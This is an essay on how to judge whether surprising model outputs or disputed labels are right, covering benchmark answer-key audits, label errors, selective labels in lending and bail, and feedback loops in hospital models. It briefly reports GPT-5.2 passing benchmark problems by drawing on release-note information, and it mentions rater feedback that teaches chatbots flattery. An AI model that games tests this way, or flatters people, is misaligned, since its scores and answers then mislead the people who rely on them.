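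The collaboration presented the result as an anomaly in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*. It said that an unknown systematic effect might explain the early arrival, and deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation. The physicists also used a blind analysis. They worked with outdated timing corrections, which produced a meaningless gap of more than 1,000 nanoseconds, and put in the current ones only at the end. Blinding the analysis in this way could not reveal a fault in the equipment.

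In the autumn they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which made each departure time easier to determine. Twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the analysis of the longer pulses as the cause, but the repeat used the same clock, so a clock error could still have caused the result.

In February 2012, the collaboration announced that it had found two faults in the timing system. A fibre-optic cable that carried the GPS time signal to the detector's main clock was not properly plugged in, so the signal arrived about 73 nanoseconds late. This made the clock run behind and the neutrinos appear early. The clock's oscillator also ran at slightly the wrong frequency, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector confirmed that OPERA's clock had been off by about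 73 nanoseconds since 2008.

After correction, the neutrinos' lead shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, which was less than the uncertainty. ICARUS, another experiment under the same mountain, also measured a neutrino speed consistent with that of light. The physicists who had expected a mistake were right, but finding it took months of work on the hardware.

### Coding tests that reject working code

The South Pole readings misled NASA because the team was using them as an answer key. AI researchers face the same risk with benchmarks, the problem sets they use to score models. When a strong model fails a problem that experts have vetted, researchers can conclude that the model was wrong or check the answer key.

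SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from real software projects. A model reads a description of each bug and writes a fix, which must pass automated tests that the model can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by asking engineers to remove unfair problems from an earlier set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws.

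In 49 of the 82, the tests required details the description never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description left out. The remaining seven had other problems.

OpenAI describes the 59.4% both as problems whose tests reject working code and, more broadly, as problems with flaws in the tests or the description that make them extremely difficult or impossible. Either way, the figure is a share of problems, not answers. A model can write bad code for a problem with bad tests, so we can't conclude that 59.4% of o3's failed attempts were right.

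The figure also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, and unfairness makes a problem harder. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit didn't cover 362 of those 500.

In a much smaller check, reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked maintainers of three of the software projects to review 31 fixes that had failed the tests. The fixes covered 27 problems, and the reviewers found valid fixes for only one of them. With so few problems, the true share with valid fixes that the tests had rejected could be nearly 20%. The reviewers may also have dismissed fixes that worked but were badly written, since they would have turned down about half of the fixes that passed the tests, some of them only for poor style.

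A flawed benchmark can also make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning contained information about a required setting from the software's release notes. People who expected GPT-5.2 to do well had little reason to question those passes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The human reviewers found that 9.4% of the problems had tests weak enough to let an incomplete fix pass. The company Datacurve judged about a third of the benchmark verdicts it reviewed to be wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark,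 so this figure needs independent confirmation.

### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12, a combined 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

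Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed much the same. The old answer key had therefore made the models look weaker than they were but had not badly distorted comparisons between them.

Like OpenAI's figure, the 42% is a share of problems, so it can't be used to work out how many rejected answers were right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records some corrections from earlier in 2026 that show why. In one problem, the automatic grader was at fault, so Epoch AI could re-mark the old answers, and five were correct. In another, the problem statement was wrong, so the old answers were answers to a different question. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to all the models that had scored above 10%, and only two solved it. In a third, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but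 the author had meant to ask a different one.

How many "wrong" marks are mistaken depends on the model as well as the key. Let e be the share of problems with a faulty key, and s the share of problems that the model really solves. Assume that a faulty key rejects every answer, and that the model does equally well on sound and faulty problems. Then:

share of "wrong" marks given to right answers = e × s / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − s))

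With e at 42%, this gives:

| Problems the model really solves | "Wrong" marks given to right answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 79% |

The assumption overstates the effect of errors in the key, because some faults don't affect the marking. The real shares are probably lower, but the trend should hold. A researcher was usually safe in blaming the model for a mismatch when models could solve few of these problems, but as models improve, a mismatch becomes a better reason to check the key. Checking matters even more if someone plans to train a model on those answers.

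### How often a disputed label is wrong

Audits of labelled datasets come closer to measuring how often a model is right when it contradicts the accepted answer. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used models to search ten popular datasets for labels that were probably wrong. Human reviewers then checked the suspect examples and found that, on average, 51% of those they checked had a faulty label.

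"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in an average dataset were wrong. Among the labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, about half were wrong. That share varied widely between datasets. It was 15 of 100 in MNIST, a clean set of handwritten digits, and 2,916 of 5,440 in ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

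The model was not always right when a label was faulty. Some photographs showed several objects, and sometimes neither the label nor the model's suggestion fitted. Reviewers preferred the model's suggestion for only about a quarter of the disputed ImageNet labels.

Those models are now old, but later audits have found errors in newer datasets too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a popular set of multiple-choice questions and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% did. A dataset's overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on a particular topic.

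### False positives in online experiments

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2022), by Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte, analyzed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial online testing platform. It estimated that about 70% of the changes tested had no effect, and that 18% to 25% of the results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level were false positives.

The share of significant improvements that are false depends on how often a company's ideas work, as Kohavi's figures for Bing showed. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022), Kohavi, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer calculated that this share would be about 6% where a third of ideas succeed, and 26% at Airbnb's search team, where about 8% succeeded. They assumed that tests wrongly report an improvement for 2.5% of useless changes, half the rate used in the Bing calculation.

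Both estimates are far below the nine in ten that Kohavi remembered from applying Twyman's law to extreme results. But they cover significant results in general, which may not surprise anyone, since most teams hope their change will work. They also include only errors due to chance, not logging faults and other mistakes that can produce an absurdly large effect. We expect surprising results to be wrong more often than 18–25% of the time, but we can't tell from these studies how much more often.

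### Why famous cases can't supply a base rate

A count of how many surprising results turned out to be real, based on cases like the ozone hole and OPERA, would mostly reflect which cases people remember. Suppose analysts get 1,000 surprising outputs, of which 50 reflect real effects and 950 are errors. If one in five of the real effects becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the errors does, people will remember about ten of each. Someone who studied the famous cases would conclude that surprising results are right about half the time, when the true rate is 5%.

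The bias could also run in the other direction. An analyst who deletes a surprising result usually leaves no record of it, and some of those results must have been real. OPERA's error is famous because the collaboration announced its result publicly. If a technician had tightened the cable before the announcement, hardly anyone outside the experiment would have heard of the error.

Even a complete list of investigated cases would not show how often surprising results are correct, because people choose what to investigate. They may follow up the surprises they find exciting, or the ones that look most like mistakes. OpenAI, for example, chose its 138 problems because they were likely to contain errors.

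A fairer method is to choose which surprising outputs to test before anyone knows how they will turn out. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, did something like this with a neural network trained on people's choices between lotteries. They searched for choices where the network predicted that people would violate expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, and found both known kinds of violation and new ones. New participants then made some of these choices for real money and violated the theory about as often as people do in the well-known cases.

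If the network's predictions had been wrong, the new experiment would have had a good chance of showing it. But Mullainathan and Rambachan call the findings preliminary, and they studied only one theory. They also looked for surprises in a model that already predicted choices better than the existing theories did. A strange output that an analyst stumbles on in an untested model should be less likely to hold up.

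To get its own base rate, an organisation would need to log every output, including those that analysts discard. Before running a model, analysts would write down how probable they think the possible results are. The organisation would then pick surprising outputs at random and investigate every one it picked. It would need to investigate a random sample of expected outputs just as thoroughly, or it could not tell whether surprising outputs are wrong more often. Ideally, the investigators would not know which outputs had surprised the analyst.

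A log of about 100 surprising outputs would be enough to estimate the share of errors to within roughly ten percentage points. The log should also count unexplained cases. If investigators trace 50 of the 100 to errors, confirm 20 as real and can't resolve the other 30, the share of errors in that sample could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

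## How overrides decide which outcomes are ever observed

Investigators can check a surprising output only if they can see what happened afterwards, and an override can prevent that. Someone refused a loan can't repay it or default on it, and a defendant kept in jail can't miss a court date. In other cases the outcome can still be observed, but the decision changes it. For example, a patient who would have lived with continued treatment may die because a doctor stopped it.

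### Missing outcomes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave the problem its name in machine learning, with bail as the main example. Judges choose whom to release, so the released defendants are not a random sample, and a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for the people kept in jail.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. Suppose doctors give a quick test to everyone and a definitive test only to those with a positive result. Nobody will discover the cases that the quick test missed, so it will seem to catch a larger share of cases than it does. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper on this bias by Begg and Greenes.

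*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are hidden from labels that never come into existence. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could show which, but a refused borrower has no repayment record.

Missing outcomes make it hard to tell how accurate a model is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing credit models on approved applicants is a misleading guide to their accuracy for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that such tests may overstate accuracy where it matters most. For example, if a court jails everyone a model rates as dangerous, no outcome can show that the model was wrong about them.

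Following a model strictly also hides outcomes, and some overrides reveal them. When a loan officer approves someone the model would have refused, the bank finds out whether that person repays. The override rates in the bail study imply that in about 10% of cases judges hid an outcome by detaining someone the algorithm would have released, and in about 8% they revealed one by releasing someone it would have detained.

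### A belief that nobody tests

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 5% of applicants from a certain group would default. The loan officers believe the figure is 20%, so they dismiss the prediction and refuse everyone in the group. A year later the bank has seen no defaults and no repayments from these applicants, so the officers have no reason to change their minds. When the bank retrains the model on its approved loans, the data include nobody from the group, and the new model's predictions for the group are based only on other borrowers.

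Approving only the most impressive applicants would not help much. If 20 people with excellent references get loans and only one defaults, the officers can reasonably say these 20 were exceptions.

Approving 50 of the applicants at random would be a much better test. The chance of five or fewer defaults is 96% if the true default rate is 5%, but only 5% if the true rate is 20%. Ten loans would be too few, because the chance of at most one default is 91% at the lower rate and still 38% at the higher one.

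The exact number of defaults matters too. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 90% chance that the default rate is 20% and a 10% chance that it is the model's figure of 5%. After three defaults among the 50 loans, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the model's figure to about 85%. After five defaults, the probability would be only about 20%, because exactly five defaults are only 2.2 times as likely at a 5% rate as at a 20% rate. The true rate could also lie between the two. A 10% rate would produce five or fewer defaults about 62% of the time, so the bank would need more loans to rule it out.

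### Retraining on accepted applicants

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a bank can make a mistake like this worse by regularly retraining its model.

Their work builds on a theory about models that change the people they predict. Applicants may change their finances to get a better credit score, for instance, so the bank's next data differ from its last. Earlier researchers had proved that if people don't react too strongly, and the model's loss function meets certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model, one that fits the data produced by its own use and so no longer changes when retrained. But these researchers assumed that the bank sees everyone's outcome, including those of people it refused.

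Valdrighi and colleagues' counterexample uses a population that doesn't react to the model at all. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the value x = −1 on some characteristic, and one in ten has x = +1. The model has a single weight θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and it predicts:

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

This model can raise its prediction for one type of applicant only by lowering it for the other. If the bank saw all the outcomes, the best weight would be 0, at which the model predicts a 50% chance of repaying for everyone. That is a poor prediction, but any higher weight would make it even less accurate for nine applicants in ten.

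Now suppose the bank starts with a weight above 0 and lends only to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Only applicants with x = +1 qualify. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight up to B. If B is 3, the model now gives these applicants a 95% chance of repaying and gives everyone else 5%, although everyone else would have repaid too. The two solutions are as far apart as the range of weights allows, and the gap grows without limit as B increases.

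The example shows only what can happen, not how often, and it measures distance in weights rather than money. A more flexible model could estimate each type separately and need not make this mistake. But it would have no data on the refused type, so its prediction for that type would depend entirely on its assumptions.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants in each. Training only on accepted applicants left the model further from the stable solution than their own method did. A method that reused data from earlier rounds barely improved on this, so more data of the same kind was not enough.

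Their method uses similar applicants whom the bank accepted to set a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and trains the model against the worst case between those limits. Suppose one unit of difference between two applicants can change the chance of repayment by at most 15 percentage points. If accepted applicants one unit away repay 70% of the time, the refused applicant's chance must be between 55% and 85%. But the bank can't learn the 15-point figure from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

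### The price of random approvals

Random approvals cost money when the officers are right. Suppose each repaid loan earns the bank $100 and each default costs it $600. At a 20% default rate, the 50 trial loans would lose about $2,000 on average. At 5%, they would earn about $3,250, and the bank would learn that it had been turning away profitable customers.

Suppose the bank gets 1,000 applications a year from this group and will approve them all next year if the trial produces five or fewer defaults. Approving them all would earn $65,000 if the default rate is 5% and lose $40,000 if it is 20%. For someone who is 90% sure the officers are right, the trial should cost about $1,500 and next year's loans should add an expected gain of about $4,500, so the trial is worth running even for someone who expects it to fail. With fewer than about 330 applications a year, the expected cost of the trial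 would exceed the expected gain from that year's loans.

A lender in South Africa ran a trial like this because its managers thought branch staff were too strict. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes how loan officers sorted the applicants they had rejected into marginal and hopeless cases. The officers then received computer instructions to approve some of the marginal applicants, chosen at random. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports a sample of 787 people.

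The officers in the trial were supposed to follow the computer's decisions, but they approved only 53% of the applicants it selected for approval. The lender therefore saw repayments only from applicants an officer had agreed to approve. These may have been the safer half, since the officers had financial reasons to avoid risk.

The managers seem to have been right. The extra loans were probably profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans, and the size of the profit depends on assumptions about costs. The lender merged into a banking group before it could act on the results.

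It is harder to say whether the trial was fair to the applicants. The loans cost 200% a year, and the median loan was 40% of the borrower's monthly income. Nobody told the applicants that chance had played a part in the decision. Six to twelve months later, applicants selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. But Karlan and Zinman also found more depression and stress among them. The research network J-PAL later reported that symptoms of depression fell among men, although stress rose.

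A similar experiment with small businesses in Manila had less encouraging results. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts* describes the effects as diffuse and surprising. Some businesses may have become more profitable, apparently by shedding workers, and borrowers moved away from formal insurance. A lender therefore can't assume that a random approval helps the borrower.

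Approving people at random is easier to defend than refusing them at random, because nobody loses a loan they would otherwise have received. A lender can also limit the trial to marginal cases, cap the losses and tell applicants how it works. These safeguards work less well in courts, where a random release could put other people at risk. In hospitals, a random decision could deny someone necessary care, which is why the pneumonia researchers ruled out a trial.

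### Learning from lenient decision-makers

An organisation can sometimes get similar evidence by comparing its staff, using a method Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random. The most lenient officer approves 90 in every 100 and a stricter one approves 60. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes the bank knows, and removes the 30 that the model rates riskiest. The analyst then compares defaults among the remaining 60 with those among the stricter officer's 60. If the model's 60 have fewer defaults, the model is better than the stricter officer at choosing borrowers.

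Contraction doesn't require anyone to approve loans as an experiment. But it can't show whether applicants whom even the most lenient officer refused would have repaid. In the example of the 5% group, every officer refuses everyone, so there are no repayment outcomes to compare.

Standard statistical corrections have the same difficulty, because they typically give extra weight to accepted people who resemble those the bank refused, and here there are none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is sensible if they agree because they know something, as when every doctor would admit a patient with obvious symptoms. But the loan officers also agree with one another, and filling in the missing outcomes from their opinions would make the untested 20% figure look like data.

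### False alarms that come true

A hospital can also record an outcome that its own decision caused. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates this with a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient may get only comfort care and die as a result. The hospital then records a death, which makes the wrong prediction look correct.

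The simulation used records of about 31,000 patients, of whom about 10% had died. It repeated four steps:

1. The model predicts whether each patient in a new batch will die.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who actually survived, the program changes that patient's label to "died" with a fixed probability, which represents how far clinicians trust the model.
3. All other labels stay as they were.
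4. The program updates the model on the new labels and resets the alarm threshold to keep the false-positive rate at its target, usually 20%, on the data gathered so far.

The false-positive rate is the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death. The researchers measured it on separate records with correct labels, where it could rise even though the program kept resetting the threshold.

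Among 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the model raises 180 false alarms. If clinicians accept all of them, the hospital records 280 deaths instead of 100, and if they accept half, it records 190. Either increase would alarm staff at a real hospital, and Adam and colleagues call the study a worst-case analysis. They changed labels only after false alarms because they assumed that patients whose deaths the model missed would die even with treatment.

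With complete trust, the false-positive rate kept rising as the updates continued. It rose fastest when the researchers made one small adjustment using only the newest batch. Refitting the model each year on the previous year's data alone was also among the worst methods, although an earlier study had found it the best way to keep up with a change in the hospital's record system. The rate rose least when they used all the data, including the original training records, because the older, correct labels diluted the false ones.

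The amount of original data also mattered. In a separate test with a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 20% to 46% after only 30 new patients. The rate for a model trained on 1,000 patients was still 19% after 20 new patients, and by then a statistical check had detected the feedback loop.

A hospital that watched only the AUC could easily miss the problem. In one experiment, the AUC stayed steady while the false-positive rate climbed. The model still ranked patients in much the same order of risk, but it placed more of the survivors above the alarm threshold.

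The false-positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians accepted between 50% and 90% of the false alarms than when they trusted the model blindly. The clinicians' own error rate made little difference. The researchers also tried letting trust fall as the model's false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose threshold moved in a way that made it look better on the original records. The simulated clinicians had an advantage over real ones because they learned the model's error rate from correct labels. Real clinicians would see the hospital's own records, in which the false alarms appear to have been right.

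The simulation therefore gives a good reason not to follow a model blindly, but it is not evidence that overriding one damages the data.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that repeated updates can eventually lead a model to predict its own earlier outputs instead of what happens to patients. By then, nobody can tell which errors in the labels came from people and which came from the model.

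### When the doctor is wrong

Adam and colleagues did not test mistaken overrides, which are the opposite error from accepting a false alarm. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient will survive with treatment, but the doctor is convinced that the patient is dying and gives only comfort care. The patient dies because the doctor withheld treatment, but in the records the doctor appears to have been right and the model wrong. The next model trained on those records then learns to predict death for similar patients.

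The damage might not grow as quickly as in the simulation. A model tends to make the same mistake about every similar patient, while different doctors make different mistakes, some of which may cancel out. But if doctors share a mistaken belief, such as that patients over 90 rarely recover from a certain illness, they will all err in the same direction. The loan officers share a belief of this kind, but unlike the doctors' decisions, which produce false outcomes, their refusals produce none.

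### Correct warnings that look wrong

Acting on a model's correct warnings can also distort the data used to retrain it. When staff heed a warning and save the patient, the hospital records a survival, as it did for the asthma patients, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using simulations based on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems.

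In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and 5% of its correct warnings saved the patient. After one round of retraining, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose warnings had not affected outcomes. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, it correctly gave no warning for 27% of survivors instead of 44%, so staff would have faced many more false alarms. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

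These figures also assume that staff neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as safe, and that those patients die. On a ward where one patient in ten would otherwise die, this neglect would change about as many labels as the successful warnings do at the 5% setting. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 can't be attributed to successful warnings alone.

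One model can also change the data used to train another. In a second simulation, a hospital used a model to prevent kidney injury, which sometimes leads to death, and later trained a new model to predict deaths. When 5% of the correct kidney warnings worked, only 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data became survivals, but the share of survivors that the new model correctly identified fell from 63% to 58%. That drop is surprisingly large for so few changed labels, and other researchers should try to replicate it. When half the warnings worked, 185 labels changed and the share fell to 54%.

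The labels changed because patients survived, so a lower score after retraining does not mean that the first model did harm. A hospital that stopped using the model would get cleaner data, but some of those patients would die.

### Evidence from a working hospital

Researchers in Toronto have tried to estimate how often this happens. St. Michael's Hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to warn staff when patients on its medical wards may deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a study presented in 2025, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts. They surveyed clinicians and read patients' charts to judge how often an alert had prevented a bad outcome, then used those judgments to simulate retraining the model.

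Their observations best matched a simulation in which an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. In each round of retraining, contamination reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger effect after one round, even though they assumed that fewer warnings worked. The models, patients and assumptions all differ, so the two results don't directly conflict. Because the 10% figure comes from only 100 alerts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, even if the researchers judged every case correctly. Judging the cases is hard because nobody can see what would have happened without the alert.

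Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed, so the alerts they rejected probably changed patients' care the least. Those patients' outcomes are therefore a fairly clean test of whether the model was right. A lender that refuses a loan gets no such test, because it never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. The drawback for the hospital is that it learns a rejected alert was correct when the patient gets worse.

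Colacci and colleagues found that removing possibly contaminated outcomes before retraining may help. They removed every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. This also removes false alarms, because patients who were never in danger have the same record. The only alerts left in the retraining data are those followed by a bad outcome, so the model may become too confident in its warnings. Adam and colleagues had earlier got their best results by removing every patient for whom the model predicted death, whether or not the patient died. But on their data this improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so the gain doesn't show how well the method repairs contaminated labels.

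An analyst could remove far fewer patients if the hospital recorded which predictions staff had acted on, as Vaid and colleagues recommend. Even then, in their simulations, dropping patients whose care had changed, or flagging in the data that a prediction had affected them, restored some measures of accuracy but did not bring false alarms back down to their original level.

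## How rejected outputs become labels for the next model

A refused loan leaves no outcome to learn from, but many organisations train models without waiting for outcomes. A model classifies an image or a payment, a person accepts or corrects the classification, and the person's answer becomes the training label. If the person rejects a correct output because it looks wrong, the next model learns from an incorrect label.

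This can also happen when nobody reviews individual cases. Software can delete unusual records, an engineer can alter what a model has learned, and people who rate a chatbot's answers can teach it to say what they like to hear.

### Reviewers' corrections

How often people expect to see a rare finding affects whether they recognise it. When positive cases are rare, people answer "no" more readily and miss more of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images.

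The 290 workers judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, a cancerous type. A third of the images had known answers, and workers got feedback only on these. The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback images at 20% for some workers and 50% for others. Among the unlabelled images, the share was 20% for everyone. Some workers answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

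Workers whose feedback contained 20% blasts missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images. They also reported a blast in 10–15% of the images that had none. Workers whose feedback contained 50% blasts missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, although the images they were labelling had the same share of blasts.

The researchers then combined nine workers' answers for each image, as labelling companies often do. With yes-or-no answers and 20% feedback, the combined labels missed 28% of the blasts. Neural networks trained on those labels missed 24% of the blasts in new images, so they reproduced most of the workers' error. The networks may have missed slightly fewer because some of the workers' misses were random, so similar cells elsewhere in the data were labelled correctly.

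Collecting more votes and taking the majority makes the result worse whenever the average person is wrong more often than right. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the images showed blasts, and the students missed 51% of the blasts. If each person independently catches 48.9% of the blasts, a majority vote of three people catches 48.4%.

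Asking for probabilities worked better, because a worker who says 40% gives more information than one who says no. The researchers corrected each worker's probabilities, averaged them, and then corrected the average with the same formula. If p is the probability before a correction and f the probability after it, then:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The images with known answers determine α and β. In one example, about three-quarters of the images that the group had rated between 29% and 43% were blasts, and the final correction moved many of these above 50%. With 20% feedback, the corrected labels missed about 9% of the blasts and gave false alarms for about 3% of the other images. Among 1,000 images with 200 blasts, that means 18 misses instead of 56, and about 24 false alarms. Correcting only the individual workers was harmful because the group average then missed more than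 half of the blasts.

These workers labelled the images themselves and never saw a model's output, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers reject correct detections. It does show that expectations can change labels and that the changed labels can affect a model trained on them. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) describe a loop in which biased outputs influence people's decisions, which then become training data for the next model. They support the first step with hiring experiments in which participants mirrored a moderately biased system's preferences and resisted only when the bias was extreme. They give no measurements of how such decisions affect a later model.

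### Three rounds of rejected detections

An invented example shows how much damage wrong rejections could do. Suppose a model correctly detects a pattern in 1,000 cases, but reviewers wrongly reject 30% of them and the team labels those as negatives. The next model, trained on these labels, finds only the kinds of cases marked as positive. The team then repeats the process on new data with the same mix of cases.

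| Model | True cases it finds | Wrongly rejected by reviewers | Positives left for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| First successor | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| Second successor | 490 | 147 | 343 |

After three rounds, the newest model finds 34% of what the original found. The usual measures would not show this decline. Reviewers accept 70% of the correct detections in every round, and each successor scores perfectly when the team tests it on its own labels, because it finds every positive in them. Only the number of detections falls, and a team that believes the pattern is rare may welcome that.

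The 34% figure holds only if reviewers reject the same share in every round, nobody adds missed cases from another source, such as a laboratory test, and the team doesn't keep the older labels. The model must also find nothing that its labels left out, which is the least realistic of these conditions.

If reviewers rejected 30% of cases at random, 70% of any group of similar cases would still be labeled positive. A flexible model would give each of them about a 70% chance of being positive, so with an alarm threshold of 50% it would still find them all. If reviewers instead always rejected the same odd-looking 30%, the first successor would miss those cases, but reviewers would then have no more cases to reject, and the share found would stop falling at 70%.

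To reach 34%, reviewers have to become stricter as the model becomes narrower, rejecting the oddest 30% of whatever remains. This could happen if their feedback images come from earlier labels, because each round would then contain fewer positives, and the workers on DiagnosUs missed more blasts when their feedback contained fewer of them. However, the researchers did not run repeated rounds.

Their networks missed 24% of the blasts, while the labels missed 28%, which suggests that a model can recover some of what its labels lack. If each successive model recovered rejected cases at the same rate, about one in seven, 41% of the original detections would remain after three rounds.

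### Filters for outliers and suspect labels

Many teams use software to remove suspicious records before training. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes two common rules for outliers. The z-score rule removes values more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, typically three. The interquartile rule takes the range that holds the middle half of the values and removes any value that lies beyond either end by more than 1.5 times the range's width.

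The z-score rule can miss extreme values because they pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. The interquartile rule avoids this problem but can be too strict. In *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (2025), it removed normal variation that reflected real changes in the rock. Isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 23 of 28 anomalies in the same data and wrongly flagged 4 of 162 normal records.

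Even a perfect outlier filter would not settle which values to delete, because some extreme values are true. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) separates mistakes from what it calls nuisance events. In its data, Iraq's economic output per person fell by 65% in 1991, while 90% of the growth figures lie between −5.0% and 7.8%. An economist who wants to isolate the effect of the weather has a good reason to exclude that year, but someone building a model to predict what war does to an economy would need to keep it.

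Other filters look for wrong labels. The simplest, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) explains, treats a label as an error whenever it differs from the model's top answer. This ignores the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the model is right 95% of the time. Its answers will differ from about 95 of the wrong labels, but also from about 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. A team that deletes every disputed example would throw away about five correct labels for each wrong one.

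Confident learning is a more careful method. The team trains the model on part of the data and collects its predicted probabilities for the rest, so that no prediction is for an example the model has trained on. Each class's threshold is the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. If images labelled "wolf" get an average wolf probability of 60%, and images labelled "dog" get an average dog probability of 90%, the thresholds are 60% and 90%. The method would flag an image labelled "dog" with a wolf probability of 65%, but not an image labelled "wolf" with a dog probability of 65%, since the model usually gives images labelled "dog" a much higher dog probability than that.

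This works well when errors are scattered and the model has plenty of good examples. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.967 to 0.998 for confident learning on several image datasets, which means the method nearly always ranked a wrong label as more suspect than a correct one.

Rare cases are much harder. A model that has seen thousands of ordinary moles and twenty examples of a rare skin disease may confidently classify all twenty as moles. Its disagreement with those labels looks just like evidence of labelling errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from a filtered dataset. A model trained on the remaining data could not learn that class. Uneven class sizes are pervasive in medical imaging, as *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*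 (2025) notes, so filters need particular care there.

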